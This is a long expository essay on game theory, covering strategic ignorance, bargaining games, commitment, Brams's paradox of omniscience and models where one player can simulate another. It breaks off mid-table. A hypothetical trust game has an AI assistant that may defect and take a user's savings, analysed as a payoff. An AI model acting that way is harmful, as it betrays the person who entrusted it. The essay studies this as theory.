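# Strategic ignorance: when a stronger agent gains by not simulating a committed weaker one

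## Three bargaining games and the terms needed to analyse them

Strategic ignorance is choosing not to learn something because knowing it would leave the learner worse off. In bargaining, a player who can foresee a stubborn opponent's move gives way to it, so the opponent has much more reason to be stubborn than if the player could not foresee the move.

The puzzle belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Three small games are enough to state it exactly. In each game, the stronger agent can simulate the weaker one, or "look", which means computing the weaker agent's actual choice before making its own. The weaker agent cannot simulate the stronger one. In the tables below, the rows list the weaker agent's options and the columns list the stronger agent's. The first number in each cell is the weaker agent's payoff and the second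 is the stronger agent's.

### The demand game

Two players have $10 to divide and cannot talk to each other. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. If the sum is more than 10, as when both write 6, neither player receives anything. Players who write 4 and 3 receive $4 and $3, and the remaining $3 goes to nobody.

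*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) takes this game from a 2011 post by Vladimir Slepnev and has a human play against an artificial agent that can simulate the human completely. The human has only a vague idea of how the agent works, but has heard that it predicts very well. This is enough for the human to reason that the agent will foresee a 9 and settle for 1, so the human writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

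The full table has 121 cells, but three demands are enough to show its shape:

| | Stronger demands 1 | Stronger demands 5 | Stronger demands 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaker demands 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 5 | 1, 9 |
| **Weaker demands 5** | 5, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Weaker demands 9** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A **best response** is the action that pays a player most, given what the other player does. The best response to any demand *d* below 10 is 10 − *d*, so the best response to a demand of 9 is 1. If the demand is 10, every reply pays zero, so all replies are equally good. The human in the story writes 9 instead of 10 because the other side then loses a dollar by refusing.

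A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so neither player could get a better outcome by changing their own action alone (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023, *Models in Microeconomic Theory*). Demands of 5 and 4 are not an equilibrium, because the player who demanded 4 could have had 5. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10, such as 5 and 5 or 9 and 1, is an equilibrium. There are eleven such pairs. In a twelfth equilibrium, both players demand 10 and get nothing, and neither can do better by changing only their own demand.

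The demand game has twelve Nash equilibria, so the concept does little to predict how the game will end. Osborne and Rubinstein note that Nash equilibrium identifies stable outcomes without explaining how the players reach one. The economist Thomas Schelling saw the same difficulty in ordinary haggling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) found "no resting place" within the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, because at any point in that range at least one side would have been willing to retreat further, and the other side knows it.

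### Chicken

Two drivers head straight at each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve or keep going. A driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if they crash.

| | Stronger swerves | Stronger goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Weaker goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the other driver goes straight, swerving gives a payoff of −1 and going straight gives −10, so the best response is to swerve. If the other driver swerves, the best response is to go straight, for a payoff of 1. This gives two equilibria, in each of which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Both drivers swerving is unstable because each would do better by going straight.

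If the drivers may choose at random, there is a third equilibrium, in which each goes straight one time in ten. Swerving then has an average payoff of −0.1, and so does going straight (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10)), so neither driver has a reason to change. They crash once in a hundred meetings on average. The −0.1 is a useful baseline for two drivers with nothing to tell them who should yield. By comparison, a driver gets +1 if the opponent is certain that driver will go straight.

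The demand game closely resembles chicken. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post by Gram_Stone on the forum LessWrong, limited the demand game to numbers from 0 to 3 and compared it with the prisoner's dilemma. Readers objected that chicken was the better match, and one of them pointed out a remaining difference. A driver who swerves does better if the other driver swerves too (0 rather than −1), whereas a player who demands $1 gets $1 whether the other player asks for 1, 5 or 9. The difference hardly matters here, because in both games the best reply to a hard choice is a soft one, and both have equilibria that favour either side.

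So something outside the payoff table, such as custom, has to settle who gives way. Osborne and Rubinstein discuss a similar game, in which two people want to meet at a concert but disagree about whether to hear Bach or Stravinsky. They suggest reading its two equilibria as conventions about who yields, for instance the younger person to the older. One player might also have committed in advance not to give way, which is the case that matters here.

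### The ultimatum game

In the third game, the players move in turn. A proposer offers a responder some part of $10. If the responder accepts, they get that amount and the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

The textbook analysis (Osborne, 2004, *An introduction to game theory*) works backwards from the responder's decision. A responder does better by accepting any positive offer than by rejecting it. The proposer knows this, and so offers as little as possible. If the money is perfectly divisible, the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts. With whole dollars, there are two such solutions, in which the proposer keeps either $10 or $9.

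Now suppose the responder is the weaker agent, built to follow a fixed rule such as "reject anything below $9". The proposer is the stronger agent and can compute the rule before making an offer.

| | Stronger offers $1 | Stronger offers $5 | Stronger offers $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaker accepts $1 or more** | 1, 9 | 5, 5 | 9, 1 |
| **Weaker accepts $5 or more** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 9, 1 |
| **Weaker accepts $9 or more** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9, 1 |

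The proposer's best response to each rule is to offer the least that the rule accepts. Against the rule in the bottom row, the proposer offers $9 and keeps $1. This is the same split as in the demand game, and the proposer no longer has the usual advantage of making the offer.

In the ultimatum game, simulation can affect the outcome only if the stronger agent is the proposer, because a responder who already sees the offer has nothing left to simulate. In the demand game and chicken, both players choose without seeing the other's choice, so either could simulate the other.

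The payoffs in all three tables are supposed to cover everything the players care about, and real people often care about more than money. Osborne describes the first laboratory test of the ultimatum game, run in the late 1970s with 42 economics students in Cologne. Proposers asked for 65% of the sum on average, and for 69% when the class repeated the exercise a week later. Responders turned down almost a fifth of the offers, including one of 3 marks out of 7. Perhaps they disliked unequal splits, or were applying a habit from everyday dealings, where a reputation for refusing bad offers is useful. Osborne thinks the evidence fits both explanations. Either way, a player who would give up a dollar for the satisfaction of not being pushed around has different payoffs from those in the table and is, strictly speaking, playing a different game.

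### Commitment

The responder's $9 rule helps only if the responder will stick to it. Osborne and Rubinstein note that every division of the money is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the ultimatum game, including the one where the responder gets everything. But they add that the threat behind that last equilibrium is not credible. Once a smaller offer arrives, a responder who is free to reconsider will take it.

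A **commitment** is a choice fixed in advance that its maker will not revise. Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to convince the seller that $16,000 is the limit. Any buyer could claim this, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would now cost $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer, so $16,000 really is the limit. If the seller can't undo the bet, the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

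Losing an option can help a player in a game, though it never helps a person deciding alone, leaving aside the effort of choosing. Osborne (2017), in the lecture slides *ECO316*, illustrates the difference with a challenger deciding whether to enter a market that an incumbent firm controls. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can acquiesce, which gives the challenger 2 and the incumbent 1, or fight, which leaves both with 0. An incumbent with both options will acquiesce, so the challenger enters and the incumbent gets 1. Without the option to acquiesce, the incumbent would have to fight, so the challenger stays out and the incumbent gets 2.

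Commitment also removes equilibria in the other games. If the weaker agent is committed to demanding 9, the stronger agent's only sensible reply is to demand 1, and only that equilibrium remains out of twelve. A driver's commitment to going straight removes the equilibrium in which that driver yields and the one in which both drivers choose at random.

Schelling also insists that the other side must know about the commitment. A buyer who makes the bet in secret has given up flexibility and gained nothing. Much of Schelling's essay is therefore about ways to make commitments known, such as public pledges, reputations, and negotiators with instructions they visibly cannot change. Simulation makes these unnecessary because an opponent who can compute the choice will find out about it without any announcement, which helps whoever made the commitment.

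### The Stackelberg leader

Game theorists call the player who profits in this way the **Stackelberg leader**. The leader fixes a choice first, and the other player sees it and chooses the best response. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied pairs of competing firms in the 1930s, and Osborne's 2004 textbook works through the standard case. Suppose that two firms make the same product, that the first unit would sell for about $12 more than it costs to make, and that this margin falls by $1 for every unit the two firms produce between them. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns $16. If one firm goes first, it makes 6 units and earns $18. The follower now knows the leader's output before choosing its own, but it makes only 3 units and earns $9.

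The leader is the player whose choice is fixed first, even if that player acts last. In the ultimatum game, the responder answers last, but it is the leader because its rule was in place before the proposer made an offer.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) connects this to prediction by showing that if one player always simulates the other, the simulated player becomes the Stackelberg leader. The paper mostly studies simulation as an optional move that reduces the simulator's payoff, which changes the analysis. The Stackelberg result assumes that a simulator who learns the other player's action always best-responds to it. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits how far their results apply. A stronger agent that saw the 9 and still wrote 5 would fall outside the model.

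### What "stronger" means

"Stronger" here refers only to predictive ability. The stronger agent can work out what the weaker agent will actually do, but the weaker agent can't predict the stronger one. The stronger agent doesn't necessarily have more money, more force, or a better alternative if talks fail. In the games above, both sides get the same payoff when they fail to agree, which is $0 each in the demand and ultimatum games and −10 each in chicken. So the stronger agent's poor result can't come from needing the deal more.

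Schelling complained that the phrase "bargaining power" misleads people because it suggests that the advantage goes to whoever is more intelligent, richer, physically stronger or better able to absorb losses. He argued that these qualities don't reliably help in bargaining and often hurt. The paradox of omniscience is the case where a player does worse because they know the other player's choice.

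The weaker agent can predict the stronger one's move too, but in a different way. The human who writes 9 correctly expects the machine to write 1, which led a reader in Gram_Stone's thread to object that the game is between two good predictors, one of which can for some reason only react. Another participant replied that the human knows just one general fact, that the opponent predicts accurately, and deduces the rest from it. Against an opponent who predicted badly, the human would have no basis for a prediction. The stronger agent needs no such fact about the human, because it can run the human's reasoning and see the result.

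## Why the player who predicts better can end up with less

In the demand game, the human who writes 9 gets $9 and the agent that can simulate the human gets $1. The agent gets less because the human knows about the simulation before choosing a number, not because either player miscalculates.

Against an opponent who can't predict, the human has to guess what the opponent will write. If the human guesses 5, the best demand is 5, and a demand of 9 would leave both players with nothing. An opponent who predicts perfectly and only wants money will adjust to whatever the human writes, so the human can safely write 9.

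Once the human has settled on 9, looking helps the agent, because it would get nothing if it wrote 5 without looking. The agent lost out earlier, when the human realised that it would look and chose 9 for that reason.

Soares and Fallenstein present the case as a problem for updateless decision theory, a proposal about how an ideal agent should choose. They call it "unsatisfactory that increased predictive power can harm an agent", and suggest that the human's inability to predict the agent works almost like a first-mover advantage. The comparison is good because a human who could simulate the agent might be tempted to see what it would do and adjust, and then the 9 would no longer be fixed. But the inability isn't strictly necessary, since a human who could simulate the agent but wrote 9 without doing so would do just as well.

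The human in Slepnev's game demands $9 only when the opponent is likely to foresee it, and would ask a poor predictor for less. If the human always demanded $9, there would be no paradox, because nobody could get more than $1 from such an opponent. The LessWrong post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* drew a discussion of an opponent like that, a simple program called DefectBot that always makes the hard demand, and yielding to it is plainly right.

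### Brams's paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams described the problem in a 1982 article, almost thirty years before Slepnev, and then in a book about games between people and a superior being such as God. A chapter of that book, *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), considers a superior being who can predict an ordinary person's choice. In some games, the person can exploit the being's ability simply by knowing about it.

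Brams looked for the paradox in the simplest games, with two players and two options each. Each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), without ties. There are 576 ways to fill in a table of these rankings, but only 78 distinct games, because many tables differ only by swapped rows, columns or players. Brams counts a game as vulnerable if the superior being's known foresight leads to the outcome that is best for the person but not for the superior being. Brams also requires that neither player has a dominant strategy, meaning an option that is better whatever the other player does. Otherwise the players might reach the same outcome without any prediction.

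Chicken and five other games pass this test. In all six, each player has a hard option and a soft one, likes best to be hard while the other is soft, and would rather yield than have both be hard. This leaves three ways for a player to rank the remaining outcomes:

| Ranking | Second best | Third best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Both soft | Yielding | Both hard |
| Leader | Yielding | Both soft | Both hard |
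| Hero | Yielding | Both hard | Both soft |

The names Leader and Hero come from the literature on symmetric games, and *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games* gives the payoff orders that define them. There are six possible games, three in which both players have the same ranking and three in which their rankings differ.

Here is chicken in ranks, with the weaker agent's rank first:

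| Chicken | Stronger soft | Stronger hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker soft** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Weaker hard** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the game Leader, two drivers meet at a junction that only one car can cross at a time. Each prefers to cross first, but crossing second is better than both waiting, and a collision is worst.

| Leader | Stronger soft | Stronger hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker soft** | 2, 2 | 3, 4 |
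| **Weaker hard** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |

In both games, a weaker agent that expects the stronger one to predict its move will choose the hard option and get its best outcome, because the stronger agent will yield. Suppose each outcome's rank is its payoff in dollars. Without prediction, each game has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random with even odds and average $2.50. A known predictor gets $2 in chicken and $3 in Leader, so it does worse than random choice in chicken and better in Leader. The same is true for any payoffs with these rankings. A player in the random equilibrium averages the same as they would by always being soft, so their average lies between the payoff for yielding and the payoff when both are soft. Yielding is the worse of those two outcomes in chicken and the better one in Leader.

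Brams's test therefore picks out games in which the predictor does worse than the other player, but not necessarily worse than it would have done without foresight. There are also games outside the six in which foresight does leave the predictor worse off. The textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* analyses one called Success, and uses it to model Delilah coaxing Samson to reveal the secret of his strength. Delilah's rank comes first in each cell.

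| Success | Samson keeps the secret | Samson tells |
|---|---|---|
| **Delilah doesn't nag** | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |
| **Delilah nags** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Samson and Delilah choose at the same time, Delilah does better by not nagging, whatever Samson does. Samson can work this out, so he keeps the secret and gets his best outcome. Now suppose Samson can foresee Delilah's choice, and she knows he can. If she doesn't nag, he will keep the secret and she will get 2. If she nags, he will tell and she will get 3. So she nags, and Samson misses his best outcome because of his foresight. Brams's test excludes this game because Delilah has a dominant strategy and doesn't reach her best outcome.

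Brams mentions two more games that narrowly miss the list. In these, the person gets only a second-best outcome, though the superior being still does worse. Both would prefer another outcome, but they can't reach it if the superior being is omniscient and the person knows this.

### Letting the players move again

Brams suggests that the superior being might accept the loss in return for knowing the future, but he also proposes changing the rules to avoid the loss. Under the new rules, the players' first choices only determine where they start. Either player may then switch to their other option, and the players alternate turns until one chooses not to switch. They receive payoffs only for the position where they stop. According to *Theory of Moves*, play also stops if it returns to where it started.

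Suppose that in a game of chicken, the weaker driver starts by going straight and the stronger one by swerving. With outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), the weaker driver gets 4 and the stronger one gets 2. If the stronger driver then switches to going straight, both get 1. The weaker driver can now get 2 by swerving, and does so, which gives the stronger driver 4 and ends the play. A stronger driver who foresees this will make the first switch, so the weaker driver who starts by going straight ends up with 2 instead of 4.

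A hard opening by the stronger driver fails in the same way. If both drivers start by swerving, neither wants to switch, because whoever did so would set off the same sequence and finish with 2 instead of 3. The final outcomes, with the weaker driver's rank first, are as follows:

| Where play ends in chicken | Stronger starts soft | Stronger starts hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker starts soft** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
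| **Weaker starts hard** | 2, 4 | 2, 4 or 4, 2 |

When both start hard, each driver waits for the other to back down, and the rules don't determine who will. But starting soft is never worse for either driver, so both can start soft and get 3 each. The weaker driver then no longer gains from the stronger one's foresight.

The outcomes of the other five games are less clear-cut. In Leader, for example, if both drivers start soft, one will end up crossing before the other, but the order depends on who switches first, so the stronger driver may still come second. Brams also describes a second paradox of omniscience, which affects six games and which further moves may not resolve.

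The new rules make two large assumptions. The first is that passing through a bad position does no harm. This might be reasonable for two governments in a diplomatic crisis, who can threaten each other for a week and then back down, but not for two drivers, because a collision can't be undone. The second is that the weaker player is free to retreat. If the weaker driver has removed the steering wheel, the stronger driver causes a crash by switching to going straight. The resolution therefore depends on the changed rules, and the preface to the second edition of *Superior Beings If They Exist, How Would We Know?* (Brams, 2007) calls the book's game theory "nonstandard".

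In *Game theory and omniscience* (*International Journal for Philosophy of Religion*, 2023), the philosopher Jeff Jordan argues that nothing resolves the paradox in "normal games", and that omniscience isn't the only divine property that can put a player at a disadvantage. If a normal game is one where the players choose once and simultaneously, Jordan is right that Brams's extra moves don't help, because they create a different game. This doesn't refute Brams's analysis of that different game. Which analysis is more useful in a given case depends on whether the players can take back their choices.

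Jordan's conclusion is also harder for God to escape than for a computer, because an omniscient being can't avoid knowing what the other player will do. An agent that has to run a simulation to find out can choose not to run it.

### Four conditions

The weaker agent can profit in this way only if the stronger agent simulates it and best-responds to what it sees, and the weaker agent knows this and can commit.

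Suppose the stronger agent doesn't look, and the weaker agent knows this. The weaker agent's demand can then no longer influence the stronger one's. If the weaker agent expects a demand of 5, its best response is 5, and each gets $5. But if it wrongly believes the stronger agent will look, it will still write 9, and both will get nothing. A refusal to look therefore has to be believable. It also has to cover every way of finding out the weaker agent's demand, because, as one reader of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* pointed out, a player who shows their move and leaves the room before the other has chosen gets the same result without any simulation.

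The stronger agent's predictions don't have to be perfect for a weaker agent to exploit them. In the demand game with numbers from 0 to 3, asking for 1 is safe and earns $1. Asking for 2 earns $2 if the opponent foresees it and nothing otherwise, so it earns more on average if the opponent is right more than half the time. In the $10 game, a demand of 9 beats a safe demand of 5 if the opponent's accuracy is above 5/9, or about 56%. In chicken, where a crash loses 10 and winning earns only 1, the weaker driver needs the opponent to be right more than five times in six. The required accuracy rises with the damage a wrong prediction would do to the weaker agent.

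Best-responding matters as much as predicting. An agent that sees a 9 and writes 5 anyway gets nothing instead of $1. But if the weaker agent knows in advance that the stronger one will write 5 whatever it sees, the weaker agent's best demand is 5. Being willing to give up $1 can therefore raise the stronger agent's share from $1 to $5. This policy fails if the weaker agent's commitment is fixed regardless of what the stronger agent will do, in which case the stronger agent loses the dollar. Whether an agent could have good reason to refuse the dollar once it has seen the 9 is the subject of updateless reasoning.

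Experiments with learning programs also suggest that foresight does less harm to a player who uses it to influence the opponent as well as to react. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) had pairs of programs learn to play chicken. When both programs only adapted to each other, one learned to always go straight and the other to always swerve. Other programs took into account how their own behaviour would affect what the opponent learned. In two such pairings, the program set to assume a higher learning rate for its opponent mostly went straight and got the opponent to swerve almost every time. However, these programs could influence each other throughout learning, while a player who looks once at a choice that is already fixed cannot influence it.

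Foresight is an advantage if the weaker agent doesn't know that the stronger one will predict its move. In the version of chicken where each driver goes straight one time in ten, each gets an average payoff of −0.1. Suppose one driver secretly learns what the other will do, including how any random choice will turn out. Nine times in ten the other driver will swerve, so the predictor goes straight and gets 1. The tenth time, the other driver will go straight, so the predictor swerves and gets −1, for an average of 0.8. If the other driver knew about the prediction, they would always go straight, and the predictor would get −1 every time.

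The weaker agent also has to be able to commit. In the demand game, the human commits by writing down a number, because nobody can change it afterwards. If the human could revise the number after seeing the agent's, the agent could write 9, and the human's best response would be to change to 1. The agent could still predict the human perfectly, but it would now predict that the human will give in.

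### Why prediction never hurts in a zero-sum game

Even if all four conditions hold, foresight doesn't hurt the stronger agent in a zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins the other loses. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The stronger agent wins $1 from the weaker one if the choices match and pays $1 if they don't. Without prediction, each player can do no better than choose at random, and they break even on average. A stronger agent that can predict the weaker one's actual choice wins $1 every time. Knowing this doesn't help the weaker agent, because it loses $1 whether it commits to heads or tails.

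Foresight can't hurt a player in any zero-sum game with a finite number of options. Suppose a player without foresight can guarantee an average of at least *v*, whatever the opponent does. A player with foresight can ignore what they have seen and play the same way, so their best response must also be worth at least *v*. This is true of any game. But in a zero-sum game, the highest *v* a player can guarantee is also the most they can expect against an opponent who plays well, according to the minimax theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Foresight therefore can't leave them worse off.

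In bargaining games, players can hope for much more than they can guarantee. No demand in the $10 game guarantees any money, since the other player might ask for all $10, but two players who each ask for $5 both get it. In chicken, swerving guarantees at least −1, which is what the known predictor gets, while two drivers who choose at random average −0.1.

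## When having the option to simulate hurts the simulator

The paradox of omniscience can hurt an agent even when it is free to decline to simulate whenever simulating would lower its payoff. In their 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues treated simulation as an extra move that a player may choose. In some games, merely having that move makes the player worse off.

### Simulation as an extra move

The model starts from a game in which two players choose at the same time. The stronger agent gains an extra move, "simulate", at a price *c*. If it simulates, it learns exactly what the weaker agent will do, including the result of any random choice, and plays a best response. The weaker agent either never learns whether it was simulated or can't react to it. The price can be zero or even negative, in which case someone pays the stronger agent to simulate.

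The value of simulating depends on how the weaker agent plays. The **value of information of simulating** is the average payoff from best-responding to the weaker agent's actual move, minus the best average payoff for a player who knows only how likely each move is. In the version of chicken where each driver goes straight one time in ten, simulating the other driver raises a driver's average payoff from −0.1 to 0.8, so its value is 0.9. If the other driver is certain to go straight, the value is zero, because the best response is to swerve with or without simulating.

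The payoff from simulating is therefore the best payoff without simulating, plus the value of information, minus *c*. The stronger agent always simulates if the value of information is greater than *c* and never simulates if it is less. If it simulates only some of the time in equilibrium, simulating and not simulating must be equally good, so the value of information is exactly *c*. The agent then gets no more, on average, than it would from its best move without simulating.

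By the same reasoning, an equilibrium of the original game in which neither player randomises survives at any simulation price of zero or more, because a simulation would reveal nothing. An equilibrium in which the weaker agent randomises survives only if the price is at least the value of information. In chicken, the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random disappears if the price is below 0.9.

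### The commitment game

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the harm with what they call the commitment game. The stronger agent chooses U or D, and the weaker agent chooses L or R. Unlike the earlier tables, this one shows the stronger agent's moves in the rows and lists its payoff first; the last row is the extra move.

| | Weaker plays L | Weaker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger plays U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
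| **Stronger plays D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stronger simulates** | 2 − *c*, 1 | 1 − *c*, 2 |

Without the last row, the game has one equilibrium. The weaker agent does better with L whatever the stronger agent does (3 instead of 2 against U, and 1 instead of 0 against D). The stronger agent can work this out from the table, so it plays D and gets 2, while the weaker agent gets 1.

The weaker agent would rather play R and have the stronger agent reply with U, which would give the weaker agent a payoff of 2. But a stronger agent that can't see the switch to R will keep playing D, and the weaker agent will get nothing.

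If simulating is free, it weakly dominates both U and D. It does as well as D against L and better than D against R, and it does as well as U against R and better than U against L. The weaker agent therefore has good reason to expect the stronger one to simulate, and if it expects this, it should play R. The stronger agent then sees R and replies with U, so the stronger agent gets 1 and the weaker agent gets 2. This is an equilibrium because the weaker agent would get only 1 by switching to L, and the stronger agent can't get more than 1 against R. The stronger agent's payoff is half of what it was before it could simulate.

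The old equilibrium still exists, because D and simulating both pay 2 when the weaker agent is certain to play L. But it is not trembling-hand perfect, which means it doesn't survive small mistakes. If there is any chance that the weaker agent will play R by mistake, simulating pays the stronger agent more than D. And once the weaker agent thinks the stronger one is more likely to simulate than to play D, it prefers R.

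If someone pays the stronger agent 0.1 each time it simulates, simulating yields 2.1 against L and 1.1 against R, which is more than either U or D yields against the same move. The stronger agent therefore always simulates, and the weaker agent always plays R. The old equilibrium no longer exists, and the stronger agent's payoff falls from 2 to 1.1, including the subsidy.

**Simulation with a penalty of 0.2.** If simulating lowers the stronger agent's payoff by 0.2, there is no equilibrium in which it always simulates and the weaker agent always plays R. A stronger agent that was sure of R would play U without simulating. But if it always did that, the weaker agent would switch to L and get 3. There is an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Let *s* be the chance that the stronger agent simulates, playing U the rest of the time, and let *q* be the chance that the weaker agent plays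 L.

- The weaker agent gets 3(1 − *s*) + *s* = 3 − 2*s* from L, and 2 from R whether or not the stronger agent looks. These are equal if *s* = 0.5.
- The stronger agent gets 1 − *q* from U, and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) − 0.2 = 0.8 + *q* from simulating. These are equal if *q* = 0.1.

The stronger agent simulates half the time and otherwise plays U, while the weaker agent plays L one time in ten. The stronger agent gets 0.9 and the weaker agent gets 2. Playing D would give the stronger agent only 0.2, so it has no reason to switch to it.

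Two other equilibria exist at this price. In the old one, the stronger agent plays D, the weaker agent plays L, and the payoffs are still 2 and 1. In the other, the stronger agent plays D half the time and simulates the other half, the weaker agent plays L 80% of the time, and the payoffs are 1.6 and 1. All three equilibria exist at any price above zero and below 2/3. Above 2/3, simulating is never worth the price, and only the old equilibrium remains.

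In the equilibrium that mixes U with simulating, the stronger agent's payoff is 1 − *c*/2, where *c* is the payoff deducted for simulating. Raising *c* therefore makes this equilibrium a little worse for the stronger agent, until *c* reaches 2/3 and the equilibrium disappears. In this equilibrium, the stronger agent always simulates half the time, and only the weaker agent's behaviour changes with *c*. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this is typical. The stronger agent's strategy stays the same between a finite number of threshold values of *c*, so lowering *c* doesn't necessarily make it simulate more.

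### Why being free to decline isn't enough

In the commitment game, having the option to simulate can halve the stronger agent's payoff, even when simulating is free and the agent can choose not to do it. As in the demand game, this happens because the weaker agent chooses its move expecting the stronger one to simulate. Declining to simulate doesn't help once the weaker agent has settled on R, because a stronger agent that then plays D gets 0.

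The same thing happens in many other games. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) proved that slightly more information can hurt a player in nearly every game, unless one limits in advance which changes to the game are allowed. Their standard example is a second mover, who can be hurt by seeing the first mover's choice.

But the option to simulate doesn't always do harm, even in the commitment game, because the old equilibrium still exists whether simulating is free or lowers the stronger agent's payoff. A small reduction even makes that equilibrium more robust. Catching a mistaken R adds 1 to the stronger agent's payoff, so if simulating subtracts 0.01, the agent won't simulate when it is more than 99% sure of L. The old equilibrium is most at risk when simulating is free or someone else pays for it.

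### Games in which simulation helps, and games in which it hurts both players

A player who expects the other to simulate it can in effect commit to a move. In the commitment game, the weaker agent uses this to take a larger share. In other games, it might use this to make a promise that benefits both players.

The main example from Kovařík and colleagues is a trust game. Alice has $100,000 in the bank, earning no interest, and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each make $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gets $150,000. If Alice refuses the service, neither gains anything. Without simulation, Bobble would defect if Alice trusted it, so she refuses.

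Suppose Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant's code and find out what it will do. There is now an equilibrium in which she pays for the test five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly, while Bobble defects 7% of the time. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would stop paying for tests, and Bobble would then be tempted to defect. In this equilibrium, Alice makes $16,250 on average and Bobble makes $25,000. As in the commitment game, changing the price changes only the simulated player's behavior. At a price of $1,000, Alice would still test five times in six, but Bobble would defect only 1% of the time.

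Kovařík and colleagues extend this result to all games, except some with ties, in which the weaker agent's best commitment would leave both players better off than any equilibrium without it. If simulation is cheap enough, such a game has an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game. But the bad equilibrium can still survive. If Bobble is certain to defect, Alice would learn nothing new from a test, so she refuses the service without paying for one.

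In zero-sum games, foresight never hurts the player who has it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in these games the option to simulate also never hurts the stronger agent, whatever simulation costs, and never helps the weaker one. Suppose the weaker agent picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and the stronger agent tries to guess it, winning $1 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Without simulation, the stronger agent loses 80 cents on average. If simulating costs $1, it can simulate every time, win $1 and break even.

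Simulation can also hurt both players, as the password example shows. The stronger agent proposes a joint business that earns each partner 100 if the weaker agent accepts. The weaker agent then protects the profits with a four-letter password. The stronger agent can try to steal the money by guessing the password. A correct guess gives the stronger agent 200 and the weaker agent −10, but a wrong guess sends the stronger agent to jail, for a payoff of −999. There are almost 457,000 possible passwords, so a guess would almost certainly fail, and the partners cooperate.

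If the stronger agent can simulate the weaker one, it can read the password before the weaker agent uses it. Stealing adds 100 to the stronger agent's payoff, so it would simulate and steal whenever simulating lowers its payoff by less than that. The weaker agent expects this and turns down the partnership. As in the commitment game, the stronger agent would be better off without the ability to simulate. But here the weaker agent refuses because it can't protect itself, not to exploit the stronger one, and it loses as well.

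Simulation can make people both more and less trustworthy, so an intermediate price for it is sometimes best. Kovařík and colleagues describe a deal in which Bob chooses between a joint business like the one above and a guessing game that Alice will almost certainly lose. If Alice can't simulate Bob, he would pick the guessing game, so she stays away. If she can simulate him for free, she would win the guessing game and steal the profits of the business, so Bob stays away. At a price of 101, simulating is worthwhile to avoid losing the guessing game but not to steal 100. Alice then simulates Bob a quarter of the time, and he nearly always chooses the business. Alice averages close to 100 and Bob averages 75.

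In **chicken**, the effect depends on which equilibrium the drivers would otherwise have played. If someone pays the stronger driver to look, it always looks, so the weaker driver goes straight and the stronger one swerves for a payoff of −1. Apart from the subsidy, the stronger driver's change in payoff is as follows:

| What the drivers would have done without simulation | Stronger's payoff before | Stronger's payoff after | Change |
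|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker swerves, stronger goes straight | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Each goes straight one time in ten | −0.1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Weaker goes straight, stronger swerves | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Kovařík and colleagues say that in games of this type, the random equilibrium is generally worse for both players than either of the others, so losing it could benefit the simulator. It does in the game Leader, where a known predictor does better than a player in the random equilibrium, but not in chicken with the payoffs used here, where a known predictor gets −1 and a player in the random equilibrium gets −0.1.

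These examples don't provide a simple test for whether simulation will make both players better off. Kovařík and colleagues show that this is computationally hard to determine in general. But if simulation takes few resources and a game has no ties or special relationships among its payoffs, a computer can find all the equilibria quickly, in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. One can therefore often check a particular game before giving anyone the ability to simulate.

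### When only the probabilities can be read

The 2023 model lets the stronger agent foresee even the result of a coin toss, but a real program might use randomness that nobody can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a stronger agent that can learn only how likely the weaker one is to make each move.

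In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, suppose Bob sends a robot that will choose among the three moves at random. Alice can read its program, but she learns only that each move has a one-in-three chance, which doesn't help her. If Bob instead picks at random from three robots, each built to play a single move, she can learn exactly what the chosen robot will do by reading its program.

This difference removes the benefit of simulation in the basic trust game. The 2024 paper uses slightly different payoffs, in thousands of dollars, and adds a version in which Alice can also trust Bob's robot with only part of her money:

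| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts fully** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
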